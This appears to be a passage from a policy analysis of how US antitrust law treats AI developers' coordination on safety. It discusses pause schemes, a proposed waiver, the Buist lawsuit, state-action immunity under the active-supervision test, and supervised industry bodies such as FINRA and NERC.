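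Alaga and Schuett described several versions of the scheme. In the voluntary version, developers promise nothing but would face public pressure to pause. Felstead sees little antitrust risk here, because each company decides for itself and there is no agreement to challenge. The practical weakness is that a developer that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals.

In the formal version, developers sign a contract with each other to have a third party test their models, to notify one another of failures and to pause when the contract requires it. Felstead considers the risk considerable, since competitors would be agreeing to limit both research and the supply of products. A court could treat that as a naked limit on output and condemn it under the per se rule, without hearing the safety case. Developers could reply that courts normally reserve this rule for familiar kinds of agreement, and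 no court has yet judged a pause of this kind.

The mutual-auditor version avoids a contract between the developers. Each signs its own agreement with the same outside auditor, which tests all their models. Each promises to pause if the auditor reports that its own model or another company's has failed. Felstead finds this version more defensible. If the auditor is independent and the tests are objective and leave no room for discretion, the companies have at least a plausible argument for being judged under the rule of reason. But one company's failure would still reduce another company's output.

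A court may find that link even if the developers sign separate contracts. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a retailer had persuaded toy makers, one by one, to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. Each maker agreed on the understanding that its rivals would do the same. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with each other. In the mutual-auditor scheme, the auditor would have the retailer's role, and the developers' contracts would state their dependence on one another.

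An outside auditor helps in two ways. It has no product of its own to protect, so its decision to trigger a pause is better evidence of real danger than a vote among competitors. It can also keep trade secrets from passing between companies, although some sensitive information would still get through, since anyone notified that a rival's model has failed can infer that its release will probably be late. However, the auditor cannot give the developers immunity, and its honesty does not resolve the objection in *Professional Engineers* that competitors are not allowed to decide that competition is too dangerous.

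Felstead points out that a pause works only if developers commit to it, notify each other, allow checks and punish defectors, and that all of these features also help a plaintiff prove that an anticompetitive agreement exists. The conflict would be smaller if each developer promised the auditor to pause only when its own model failed. No developer's output would then depend on a competitor's result, and the arrangement would look more like an ordinary product standard. But this narrower scheme would also do less to slow the race, because competitors could carry on with similar models until theirs failed too.

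OpenAI's charter raises the same issue. It promises that OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to agree to the assistance. Felstead thinks an arrangement to stop competing and provide assistance might count as an illegal limit on output.

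### The European carmakers

Competitors can also agree to limit safety. In July 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group about €875 million for an agreement with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. All the carmakers used systems that inject a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. At regular meetings about the technology between 2009 and 2014, they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. This assured each company that the others would not clean their exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel.

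The carmakers' offence was agreeing not to compete on doing better than the emissions limits, and the Commission did not have to show that any car broke those limits. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without price fixing or market sharing. It also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were harmless, such as standardising the opening through which drivers refill the AdBlue tank and jointly developing software to control the dose.

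For AI developers, the case distinguishes agreements that set a minimum from agreements that set a maximum. If five companies promise to test each model for at least three weeks, any of them can still test for six. If they privately agree that none will test for more than three, they have done what the carmakers did. The published rule might be the same in both cases, so to find a hidden maximum, a reviewer would need records of the companies' discussions or a participant willing to talk. The White House Accord gives no outsider a seat at its signatories' meetings on safety standards.

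A coordinated pause has a much better purpose than the carmakers' agreement. American courts might still judge it more harshly than a lax safety standard, because a pause openly limits output, while competitors can present a lax standard as ordinary technical cooperation.

### The argument over a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. He proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on checkpoints, at which a model with a certain dangerous capability would have to meet certain safety requirements before its developer could continue. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he also suggested limits on computing power, on the structure of training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need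 government mediation or antitrust waivers. Elsewhere in the essay he made a smaller request, for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as reported in The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

OpenAI said it would not wait for an exemption or new legislation. Sam Altman, its chief executive, welcomed the idea of a federal framework but wrote that the companies could begin without either. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express.

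Much of the disagreement depended on what the waiver was for. If it was for conversations about safety, OpenAI had good support. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, alluded to that statement and said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

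But the 2014 statement covers threat information such as malware signatures, and does not settle whether competitors can agree on how fast to develop a product or when to release it. Amodei was right that joint limits on computing power would be much harder to defend legally than a discussion of security flaws. By October, some companies were asking for more than a narrow waiver. AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

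Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption. Several thought the rule of reason could already separate legitimate cooperation from collusion, though many wanted the agencies to publish guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought developers' incentives had already proved unreliable and the government should regulate developers directly. The Chamber is a business lobby and named none of its contributors, so their answers do not amount to a survey of the profession. But the answers agree with public statements by lawyers such as Evan Miller, who wrote in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

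Some senators have also tried to write an exemption into law, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies.

### The moat objection

Other critics doubted the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", using a business term for protecting established companies from new competitors. He worried that regulation would keep newcomers out while an exemption let the established companies coordinate. In an earlier talk on the subject, he said he was giving his personal opinion.

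Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, argued that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has a commercial interest too. Still, he objects to who writes the rules, and an reviewer would partly address that objection if it could reject the rules, but not if it only checked compliance.

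Amodei made a different proposal in a second essay on 30 November. He asked Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but businesses that build many small, customised models cannot.

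The objection about costs is strong against a law that imposes the same audit on everyone. It is weaker against rules that apply only to the largest developers, although safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anybody can download and alter. A narrow waiver for safety discussions would impose no costs on newcomers, but the discussions could drift from safety to business, which is a reason to have an outsider attend.

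Amodei's second essay also took a position with less antitrust risk than his earlier one. He wrote that the only way to make every company comply was "to mandate it in law", and developers that pause because a law requires it are not conspiring. But someone would still have to make sure that the law did not favour the companies that had lobbied for it.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after the first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They pay for subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent all such subscribers in the United States. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this made the subscriptions less valuable. They are asking for triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement (Stan,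 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

The plaintiffs say the companies made their agreement in public, and the complaint contains no leaked emails or secret meetings. In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind accepted it in their replies the same day. The plaintiffs also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They accept that each company may slow down by itself and may ask the government for regulation, but they say rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

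*Professional Engineers* will help the plaintiffs if they can prove an agreement to slow down, but proving it will be the hard part. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs need facts that suggest an actual agreement, and companies behaving alike is not enough. Executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily promised one another anything, and in their reported replies they did not say how much anyone would slow down or for how long. OpenAI's weeks of private work with its rivals are more promising evidence, but that work may have been about testing and security. Amodei has since said that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. The delay would be lawful if Anthropic decided on it alone, but much riskier legally if OpenAI had first promised Anthropic that it would do the same.

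News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026, so the suit has not settled the law. But it shows that companies can be sued even when federal officials are willing to meet them and discuss their plans.

### Asking the government first

Companies can't protect themselves simply by telling officials what they are doing. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol argued that government officials had known about their programme and approved of it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out a formal procedure for getting approval and the companies had not used it. By the same reasoning, encouragement from the White House would not protect a pause. Developers need an official route, and several exist. (Supervision by a state government can provide a separate shield.)

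The simplest option is a business review letter. Companies describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department, which can reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. The FTC gives similar advice in advisory opinions. A favourable letter is reassuring, but it states only the department's present intentions and does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided asking for a letter because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before.

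General guidelines would help companies that don't want to submit each plan. The two agencies had guidelines for collaboration between competitors from 2000, but withdrew them as outdated in December 2024. These included "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to do harm, such as those between companies with no more than 20% of a market. The largest AI developers would probably not have qualified. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead points out that Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so his hostility to an exemption may not extend to guidance. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work between AI companies.

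The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 also protects companies in private lawsuits. Courts must judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the agencies pay only actual damages if they lose. Developers could probably use the act to design safety tests together or compare how well their models resist attack. It would not cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, and generally excludes those that restrict members' other research. Felstead proposes amending the act to allow safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

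Since 2004 the same act has protected organisations that write standards, provided that they are open, balance the interests involved and offer a right of appeal. An organisation that follows the lesson of *Allied Tube* can therefore gain legal protection. A standards authority controlled by three developers might not qualify. Even if it did, its members would remain exposed to the usual claims, because the act protects only the organisation.

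The fullest protection short of a new law comes from Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies that help provide for the national defence, and it gives the companies a defence against antitrust suits for actions taken under an approved agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let competitors coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. An agreement on AI would have to fit the statute's definition of national defence, which may be easier for an agreement about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure than for one about a general slowdown.

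In return, the companies must accept close scrutiny. The government must first determine that there is a threat to national defence or preparedness. Officials chair the meetings at which companies develop the agreement and keep a full transcript. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must then find in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it, and the Justice Department and the FTC monitor it while it is in force. A company that acts outside the agreement, or uses it to evade antitrust law, loses the defence.

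Officials using any of these routes examine an agreement mainly for harm to competition. An antitrust lawyer at the Justice Department could approve a joint test for biological danger that was far too easy to pass, because a weak test might not harm competition. Section 708 comes closer to a safety review, since an agency has to sponsor the agreement and explain its purpose. That agency would still need experts who could tell whether the test was any good.

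## Active supervision: the antitrust test for official review

American courts already let competitors restrict trade together under a condition that resembles independent review. One of the fifty states must have chosen to limit competition, and an official who isn't a competitor must examine and approve what the competitors decide. This protection, called state-action immunity, exempts the restraint from the Sherman Act, so courts don't apply the per se rule or the rule of reason. Federal agencies come under a different doctrine. The Supreme Court developed the requirement in disputes over raisins, wine, surgery, title insurance and teeth whitening, and the side claiming immunity won only the raisin case.

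### Raisins and wine

Nearly all the raisins Americans ate in 1940 came from one part of California, where state law let growers limit how many went on sale. Ten growers could ask for a plan to do this, and the state's director of agriculture then picked a committee, mostly from the growers' nominees, to draft it. A state commission had to hold a public hearing and could change the plan or refuse it. The plan then took effect only if 65% of the growers consented. The 1940 plan let growers sell only 30% of their crop freely, and the price rose from $45 a ton to at least $55.

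A grower and packer named Brown sued. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court assumed that the plan would have violated the Sherman Act if growers had made it by private agreement. But the state had adopted and enforced the plan, and the Court found no sign that Congress had meant the Act to restrain state governments. It added that a state can't create immunity simply by authorising people to violate the Act.

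California's wine pricing system tested that limit. Producers had to file price schedules with the state, and a wholesaler that charged less risked a fine or the loss of its licence. Midcal, a wholesaler in southern California, sold 27 cases for less than the Gallo winery's scheduled prices and challenged the system. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Court drew two requirements from its earlier cases. The state must clearly express a policy of limiting competition, and it must actively supervise that policy.

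California met the first requirement because its legislature had plainly meant to let producers control prices. It failed the second because no official set the prices, reviewed whether they were reasonable or monitored the market. The state only punished wholesalers who undercut the producers' prices. The Court called this a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price fixing.

A state doesn't supervise a rule just by enforcing it. This matters for laws that let a state fine an AI developer for breaking a safety framework the developer wrote itself. If several developers agreed to put the same limit on releases into their frameworks, the state could enforce a limit that no official had examined.

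### A surgeon in Astoria

Astoria, Oregon, had about 10,000 residents and one hospital, and most of the hospital's medical staff belonged to a private practice called the Astoria Clinic. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon, turned down a partnership in the Clinic and opened a competing practice. The Clinic's doctors then sent surgical patients as far as 50 miles away rather than refer them to him. Later they used the hospital's peer review, in which doctors judge a colleague's work, to try to end his right to practise there. Patrick resigned before the review finished. He sued, and a jury awarded him $650,000, which the trial court tripled.

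An appeals court found substantial evidence that the Clinic's doctors had acted in bad faith, but gave them immunity because Oregon required hospitals to carry out peer review and, in the court's view, supervised it. The Supreme Court reversed in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988) because it found no state official who could overturn a hospital's decision about a doctor. Oregon's Health Division could make sure that hospitals had review procedures, but had no say over the outcomes. The state's medical board learned of the outcomes but couldn't reverse them. The board was also hardly neutral, since a Clinic partner had chaired its earlier investigation of Patrick and drafted a reprimand, which the board withdrew after Patrick went to court. Oregon's judges might not hear such cases, and if they did, they would check only whether the hospital had used a reasonable procedure and had some evidence for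 its decision.

The doctors argued that nobody would take part in honest peer review under the threat of antitrust suits. The Court replied that they should take this argument to Congress. Congress had already passed a statute in 1986, too late to help the Clinic's doctors. It protects properly conducted peer review whether or not a state supervises it, as the LSU Law Center notes. AI developers who say that antitrust law discourages cooperation on safety are making much the same argument, and under *Patrick* they too would have to make it to Congress.

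### Rates that took effect by silence

In the early 1980s, American title insurers jointly set their fees for searching property records. They worked through "rating bureaus", which they owned and the states licensed. A bureau sent its proposed rates to the state insurance office, and the rates took effect unless the office rejected them within a set period, such as 30 days.

The offices had the power to review the rates, but at most they checked the arithmetic. In 1971, Wisconsin asked a bureau to justify an increase. It didn't get the information until 1978, and the rates stayed in force in the meantime. Montana let new rates take effect while it waited for profit data, and there is no evidence that the data ever came.

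An appeals court thought this was enough, because each state had a programme with staff, money and legal authority. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance Co.* (1992), the Supreme Court disagreed about Wisconsin and Montana and sent the cases of two other states back for reconsideration. It held that the "mere potential for state supervision" cannot replace an actual decision by the state. Companies that claim immunity must show that officials actually carried out the supervision.

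Wisconsin, Montana and 34 other states urged the Court not to grant immunity too easily, even though immunity protects states' power to regulate. If any regulatory programme could immunise the companies under it, a state that wanted only light regulation might unintentionally legalise a cartel, and voters would blame the state.

The case involved price fixing, which the Court considered the worst antitrust offence, and officials who had done almost nothing. The Court expressly left open the possibility that regulators could pass the test if they checked only a sample of decisions or occasionally missed one.

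### The dentists' letters

Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board had to be practising dentists, elected by the state's other dentists. When beauticians and mall kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and rarely about harm to customers. Most of the board's members at the time had earned substantial fees from whitening teeth. State law did not say whether whitening counted as dentistry, but from 2006 the board sent at least 47 official letters ordering the newcomers and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, and the newcomers left the market.

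The board could have asked a court for an order or written a formal rule, which a commission appointed by the legislature would have had to approve. It avoided both by sending letters instead. When the FTC brought a case against it, the board replied that it was immune as a state agency.

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. It held that a board needs active supervision, just as a private association does, if a "controlling number" of its decision-makers are active in the market it regulates. The majority reasoned that people who regulate their own market may confuse their interests with the public's without noticing, and it didn't accuse the dentists of bad faith. It also compared such boards to trade associations that write product standards, citing *Allied Tube*, in which steel companies packed a vote against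 plastic pipe.

### The four conditions

The board never claimed that anyone had supervised it, so the Court had no system of supervision to assess. It instead collected the few requirements that had stayed constant in its earlier cases:

1. The supervisor reviews the substance of the competitors' decision, as well as the procedure behind it.
2. The supervisor can veto or change the decision.
3. The supervisor actually makes a decision, because an unused power to intervene doesn't count.
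4. The supervisor is not active in the market.

Beyond these, the Court said, everything depends on the circumstances. Officials don't need to manage a board day by day.

FTC staff guidance (2015) gave state governments some of the detail they wanted. The staff expected the supervisor to act before a restriction took effect. For instance, a supervisor reviewing a rule against teeth whitening by non-dentists would hear from dentists and non-dentists, read studies of the health risks and find out what each group charged. It could rely on evidence the dental board had gathered if the board had held a proper hearing. It would then approve, change or reject the rule in writing and give reasons. The written decision is evidence that a review took place, and it lets voters see who is responsible.

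The staff also described arrangements that would fail the test. A state attorney general who only advises a board doesn't supervise it, and neither does a health secretary who sits on the board with one vote among many. An independent agency with a full staff and the legal power to veto also fails if it approves everything after only a cursory review. The guidance doesn't bind the Commission or the courts, but it shows how the agency that won the dental case read the decision.

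A board that fails the conditions loses its immunity but hasn't necessarily broken the law. Its rules then face the ordinary antitrust tests, which many reasonable safety rules would pass. The FTC staff thought states should generally prefer leaving boards subject to those tests over setting up a supervisor. They also noted that a state can avoid the problem by limiting a board to giving advice or by staffing it only with people who have no financial interest in the occupation.

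### When the market controls a board

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in the dental case, thought the majority had given states a test they couldn't apply. He asked whether a "controlling number" meant a majority, or whether a minority that could block decisions was enough. He also asked who counted as an active market participant, giving the examples of dentists who stop practising during a short term on the board and then go back, and orthodontists who regulate whitening but don't offer it.

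The FTC's staff answered most of these questions strictly. On a seven-member board that needs five votes to pass a rule, three electricians are a controlling number, because the other four members can't pass anything without one of them. Three electricians can also control a board that decides by simple majority if the other members routinely defer to them. A dentist on temporary leave still counts as active in the market, and so does the orthodontist, because the board licenses both.

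Alito's broader objection is harder to answer. He wrote that regulators can come to serve an industry in many ways, and that looking only at whether they work in it is a "rather crude test for capture". An official might depend on the industry for information, or hope for a job in it, without being active in the market. Alito concluded that courts should not try to judge capture and should treat every state agency as immune. But one could equally conclude that the fourth condition is a minimum, and that a state needs further rules to keep its supervisors independent.

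He also defended boards of practitioners, arguing that they know the subject. A dental board made up of accountants would have little reason to favour dentists, but it wouldn't know much about dentistry. The majority's answer was to let the dentists keep writing the rules, provided that somebody else reviews them. The reviewer needs enough expertise to judge a rule, which is less than it takes to write one.

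The ruling soon affected other state boards. A federal court refused to dismiss an antitrust suit against the Texas Medical Board over its telemedicine rules, according to Mondaq. The National Law Review reported that another state gave an official fifteen days to decide whether to call in a board's decision for review. That arrangement may not satisfy the third condition if the official usually lets the fifteen days pass, because a decision nobody calls in looks much like a title insurer's rate that nobody rejected. The official at the time was a medical doctor, so decisions about doctors might also fail the fourth condition.

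### An invented office for AI testing

Nobody has applied these conditions to frontier AI, but an invented example shows how they might work. A state legislature passes a law that lets AI developers write a joint standard for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The law bars developers from releasing a model in the state until the model passes, and states that the legislature accepts the resulting loss of competition. It also creates a testing office whose scientists have no ties to any developer. Three developers write a standard and submit it.

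The office publishes the draft and holds a hearing. A maker of openly downloadable models argues there that one of the tests is unfair to open models. The scientists try the tests on several models, find that one test is too easy, and make it harder. They reject the open developer's objection and explain why in a written decision. The standard takes effect only after that. This process would very probably satisfy all four conditions, and the excluded company would have to direct its complaint at the state.

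If the law instead let the standard take effect after 30 days unless the office objected, and the office was too busy to reply, the developers would have no immunity, for the same reason as the title insurers in *Ticor*. It would be a closer case if the scientists had studied the draft carefully and stayed silent because they liked it. A court might accept internal records of their work, but the developers would have to produce those records, which they wouldn't need to do if they had a written approval.

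If the office can only comment on the draft, the arrangement doesn't qualify for immunity. The Court requires a power to veto *or* modify, so the power to reject the standard is enough, even if the office can't rewrite it. This may work badly in practice, because an office that dislikes one test out of twenty would have to choose between accepting a weak test and leaving the state with no standard.

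An office that checks only whether the developers held open meetings and considered every comment would fail the active supervision test, as Oregon's Health Division did in *Patrick*. Good procedure can't give the developers immunity, though it may still help them under the ordinary antitrust tests.

If an employee of one of the three developers ran the office while on a year's leave, the FTC staff would treat that person as active in the market, so the arrangement would fail even if the director were scrupulously fair. A junior scientist on loan from a developer might be acceptable if somebody else makes the decisions. A director who owns shares in a developer but has never worked for one is a harder case, because the Court wrote about people active in a market and did not address investors. Conflict-of-interest law might disqualify that director anyway.

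Active supervision is most likely to fail after the office has properly approved the standard. For example, a small company might release an altered version of a model that passed. A committee of the three developers might then decide that the alteration makes it a new model and write to cloud providers, telling them to stop hosting it. If the approved standard doesn't define what counts as a new model, the committee is in the same position as the dental board, which decided for itself that a general ban on unlicensed dentistry covered whitening. To keep their immunity, the developers would need the office to review that interpretation as well, because the approval of a rule doesn't protect every later decision that competitors make under it.

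None of these variations depends on whether the standard makes anyone safer. In *Ticor*, the Court said it was asking whether a scheme was the state's own, not how well the state regulated. The testing office could therefore hold a hearing, write fifty pages of reasons and approve a test that any model would pass, and the developers would still be immune. The four conditions ensure that somebody other than the competitors takes responsibility for the rule, whether or not that person is good at the job.

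### What a state cannot protect

State-action immunity protects the policy of a state, so neither the president nor a federal office such as CAISI can confer it. Developers couldn't claim it for the White House Accord or for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would reportedly have no government supervisor.

A single state's approval would also have limited reach. If one state approved a three-month delay for models released there, and the developers used that approval to justify a nationwide delay, they would probably have no immunity for the other 49 states. This is a serious limitation, because few developers would want to release a model state by state. Congress could also remove the protection. In *Parker*, the Court assumed that Congress could forbid a programme like California's but had not done so.

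### Federal regulation and implied immunity

Federal regulation can also displace antitrust law, but in a different way. Sometimes Congress says in a statute whether antitrust law still applies. If the statute doesn't say, and a federal agency regulates the conduct, courts decide whether the two bodies of law can operate together. If they can't, the regulated companies get implied immunity from antitrust law. The leading cases come from the securities industry, where private stock exchanges have long made rules for their members under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

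Harold Silver traded securities in Dallas and relied on private telephone lines to member firms of the New York Stock Exchange. In February 1959 the exchange ordered those firms to disconnect him, without warning him. When he wrote, telephoned and travelled to New York to ask why, the exchange said it did not disclose its reasons. One of his two companies soon closed, which he blamed on the lost lines.

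In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange's conduct would have been a per se illegal boycott without the securities laws. The exchange argued that Congress had given it a duty to regulate its members. The Court accepted that the duty existed but rejected a general exemption. It said courts should infer a repeal of antitrust law only where the securities law could not work without one, and then only "to the minimum extent necessary" (quoted in a later case on FindLaw). The SEC had no power to review how the exchange applied its rules to a particular person, so nobody outside the exchange could correct an abuse. The exchange lost because it had refused Silver notice and a hearing.

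The Court was more generous in *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007). Sixty investors had sued ten investment banks that sold shares in several hundred technology companies during the boom of the late 1990s. The investors said the banks had agreed to sell popular new shares only to customers who accepted extra conditions, such as promising to buy more shares later at higher prices. Drawing on two decisions from 1975, the Court considered four factors:

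1. whether the regulator has legal authority over the conduct;
2. whether it uses that authority;
3. whether applying both sets of laws could subject companies to conflicting requirements;
4. whether the conduct lies at the centre of what the regulator oversees.

The second factor resembles the rule in *Ticor* that unused power isn't enough. But *Credit Suisse* went further than any of the state cases, because the Court assumed that the SEC had forbidden the conduct the investors complained about and still gave the banks immunity.

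The Court thought the line between legal and illegal conduct was too fine for juries. A bank could ask how many shares a customer hoped to own in three to six months, but it could not solicit orders for the period immediately after the shares were first sold. The same conversation might be evidence of either. Banks afraid of triple damages would avoid conversations that the SEC wanted them to have. The Court also saw little need for antitrust suits, since the SEC enforced its own rules and had to consider competition when it wrote them, and investors could still sue under securities law.

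Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the securities statutes preserve "any and all" other legal remedies, and that antitrust suits already existed when Congress wrote those words. The majority answered that the Court had rejected this argument in 1975.

The first factor is the obstacle for AI developers, because the White House Accord gives no agency legal authority over how companies test or release models. There is therefore no federal regulation for antitrust law to conflict with. If a statute gave an agency this authority and the agency began to use it, developers might have immunity for joint conduct that the agency had prohibited, even if the statute never mentioned antitrust. Their customers would then have to rely on the agency to enforce its own rules. Congress could prevent this by stating in the statute that antitrust law still applies, as it did for telecommunications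 companies in 1996. The Constitution separately limits how far Congress can delegate rule-making to the companies themselves.

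## Industry bodies that a government agency supervises

Congress has several times let an industry write its own rules on condition that a federal agency has the final say. The body that writes them is called a supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO), and companies in the industry must obey its rules because they have the force of law. In the summer of 2026, Google, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent each supported a version of this arrangement for frontier AI.

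A self-regulatory organization (SRO) belongs to the industry it oversees, so its own work isn't independent review. The independent review comes from the supervising agency and can range from a full reassessment of the SRO's work to a formality, depending on the agency's powers and how officials use them.

### From draft rule to appeal

The best-known example is FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A firm generally can't trade securities for the public without joining. FINRA's budget is $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026).

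Suppose FINRA wants to bar brokers' chatbots from recommending shares unless an employee has checked the recommendation. Its staff draft the rule and its board votes on it. FINRA then files the draft with the SEC, which publishes it and invites comments from anyone, including investors and the firms that would have to comply. The SEC approves the rule if it is consistent with the securities laws and otherwise rejects it. Minor changes take effect without waiting for approval, but the SEC can still reverse them.

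FINRA's examiners then check whether firms obey. If they find that a firm's chatbot advises customers without anyone checking the advice, they can tell the firm to fix the problem or refer the case to FINRA's enforcement staff, who may bring charges. Most firms settle, but a firm that contests the charges goes before a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine the firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or expel it.

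The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC can reduce or cancel the penalty but can't increase it. Harold Silver had no such appeal in 1959, when the New York Stock Exchange cut off his telephone lines.

The SEC approves the rules, FINRA does most of the checking, and disputes start with FINRA but can go on to the SEC. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can inspect brokerage firms itself.

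### What the agency can do to a rule

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces standards for the electricity grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Companies that own, run or use the grid vote on the drafts, which then need approval from a board of trustees from outside the industry. FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it can't write or edit a standard itself.

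In April 2013 attackers fired rifles at a substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. FERC later gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security, and NERC met the deadline. But FERC thought the word "widespread" in the draft might exempt too many important sites. FERC had no power to remove the word itself, so it approved the standard and ordered NERC to submit a version without it.

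The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority makes rules on doping and racetrack safety under the FTC's supervision. Congress gave it this role in 2020, after a series of horse deaths and a federal prosecution of trainers and vets for doping. Five of its nine directors must come from outside the racing industry. At first the FTC could only approve the Authority's rules or reject them with suggestions. In December 2022 Congress also let the FTC change them and add rules of its own.

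| | FINRA (under the SEC) | NERC (under FERC) | Horse-racing authority (under the FTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a proposed rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reject it or send it back | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrite a rule | Yes | No | Yes, since December 2022 |
| Replace a rule with its own | Yes | No, but it can order NERC to propose one | Yes, since December 2022 |

These differences matter most when a rule is weak or missing. Suppose an AI industry body proposed a test for biological danger that any model would pass. An agency with FERC's powers could send the test back several times and still not get a good one, while an agency with the SEC's powers could write a better test itself if its staff had the expertise.

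The SEC rarely uses its power to edit the rules of the bodies it supervises, as Thomas (2026) acknowledges in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. The threat of an edit may still improve the draft rules, since an industry would usually rather write a rule itself than have an agency write it. But the threat works only if the industry believes the agency might act.

### Why the Constitution demands a real supervisor

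Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't hand the government's power over people to a private group. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set wages and hours for everyone in the industry. The Court objected that some producers were regulating others whose interests might conflict with theirs.

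Congress tried again with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers worked under the commission, which made the decision. The legal case for supervised SROs relies on the same reasoning.

Lawsuits against the horse-racing authority have tested how much control an agency needs over an industry body. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, struck down the law behind the Authority because the FTC could check only whether a rule was consistent with that law, which left all the real policy choices to the Authority. Congress responded within weeks by giving the FTC the power to change the rules. Three federal appeals courts, including the Fifth Circuit, then accepted the Authority's role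 in writing rules.

The appeals courts disagreed about enforcement. The Authority can investigate people, search their premises and fine them, and the FTC reviews a penalty only after the Authority imposes it. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law in 2023. It reasoned that the FTC could use its new powers to control enforcement, for instance by requiring the Authority to get FTC approval before a search, so the law wasn't invalid in every case. The Fifth Circuit ruled in July 2024 that the enforcement powers gave a private body too much control. The Eighth Circuit agreed with the Sixth Circuit later that year.

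In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, about a private company that helps run a telephone subsidy. The Court accepted the arrangement because the company gives advice and the Federal Communications Commission makes the decisions. Three days later the Court set aside all three horse-racing judgments and told the appeals courts to reconsider them, without saying which of them had been right about enforcement.

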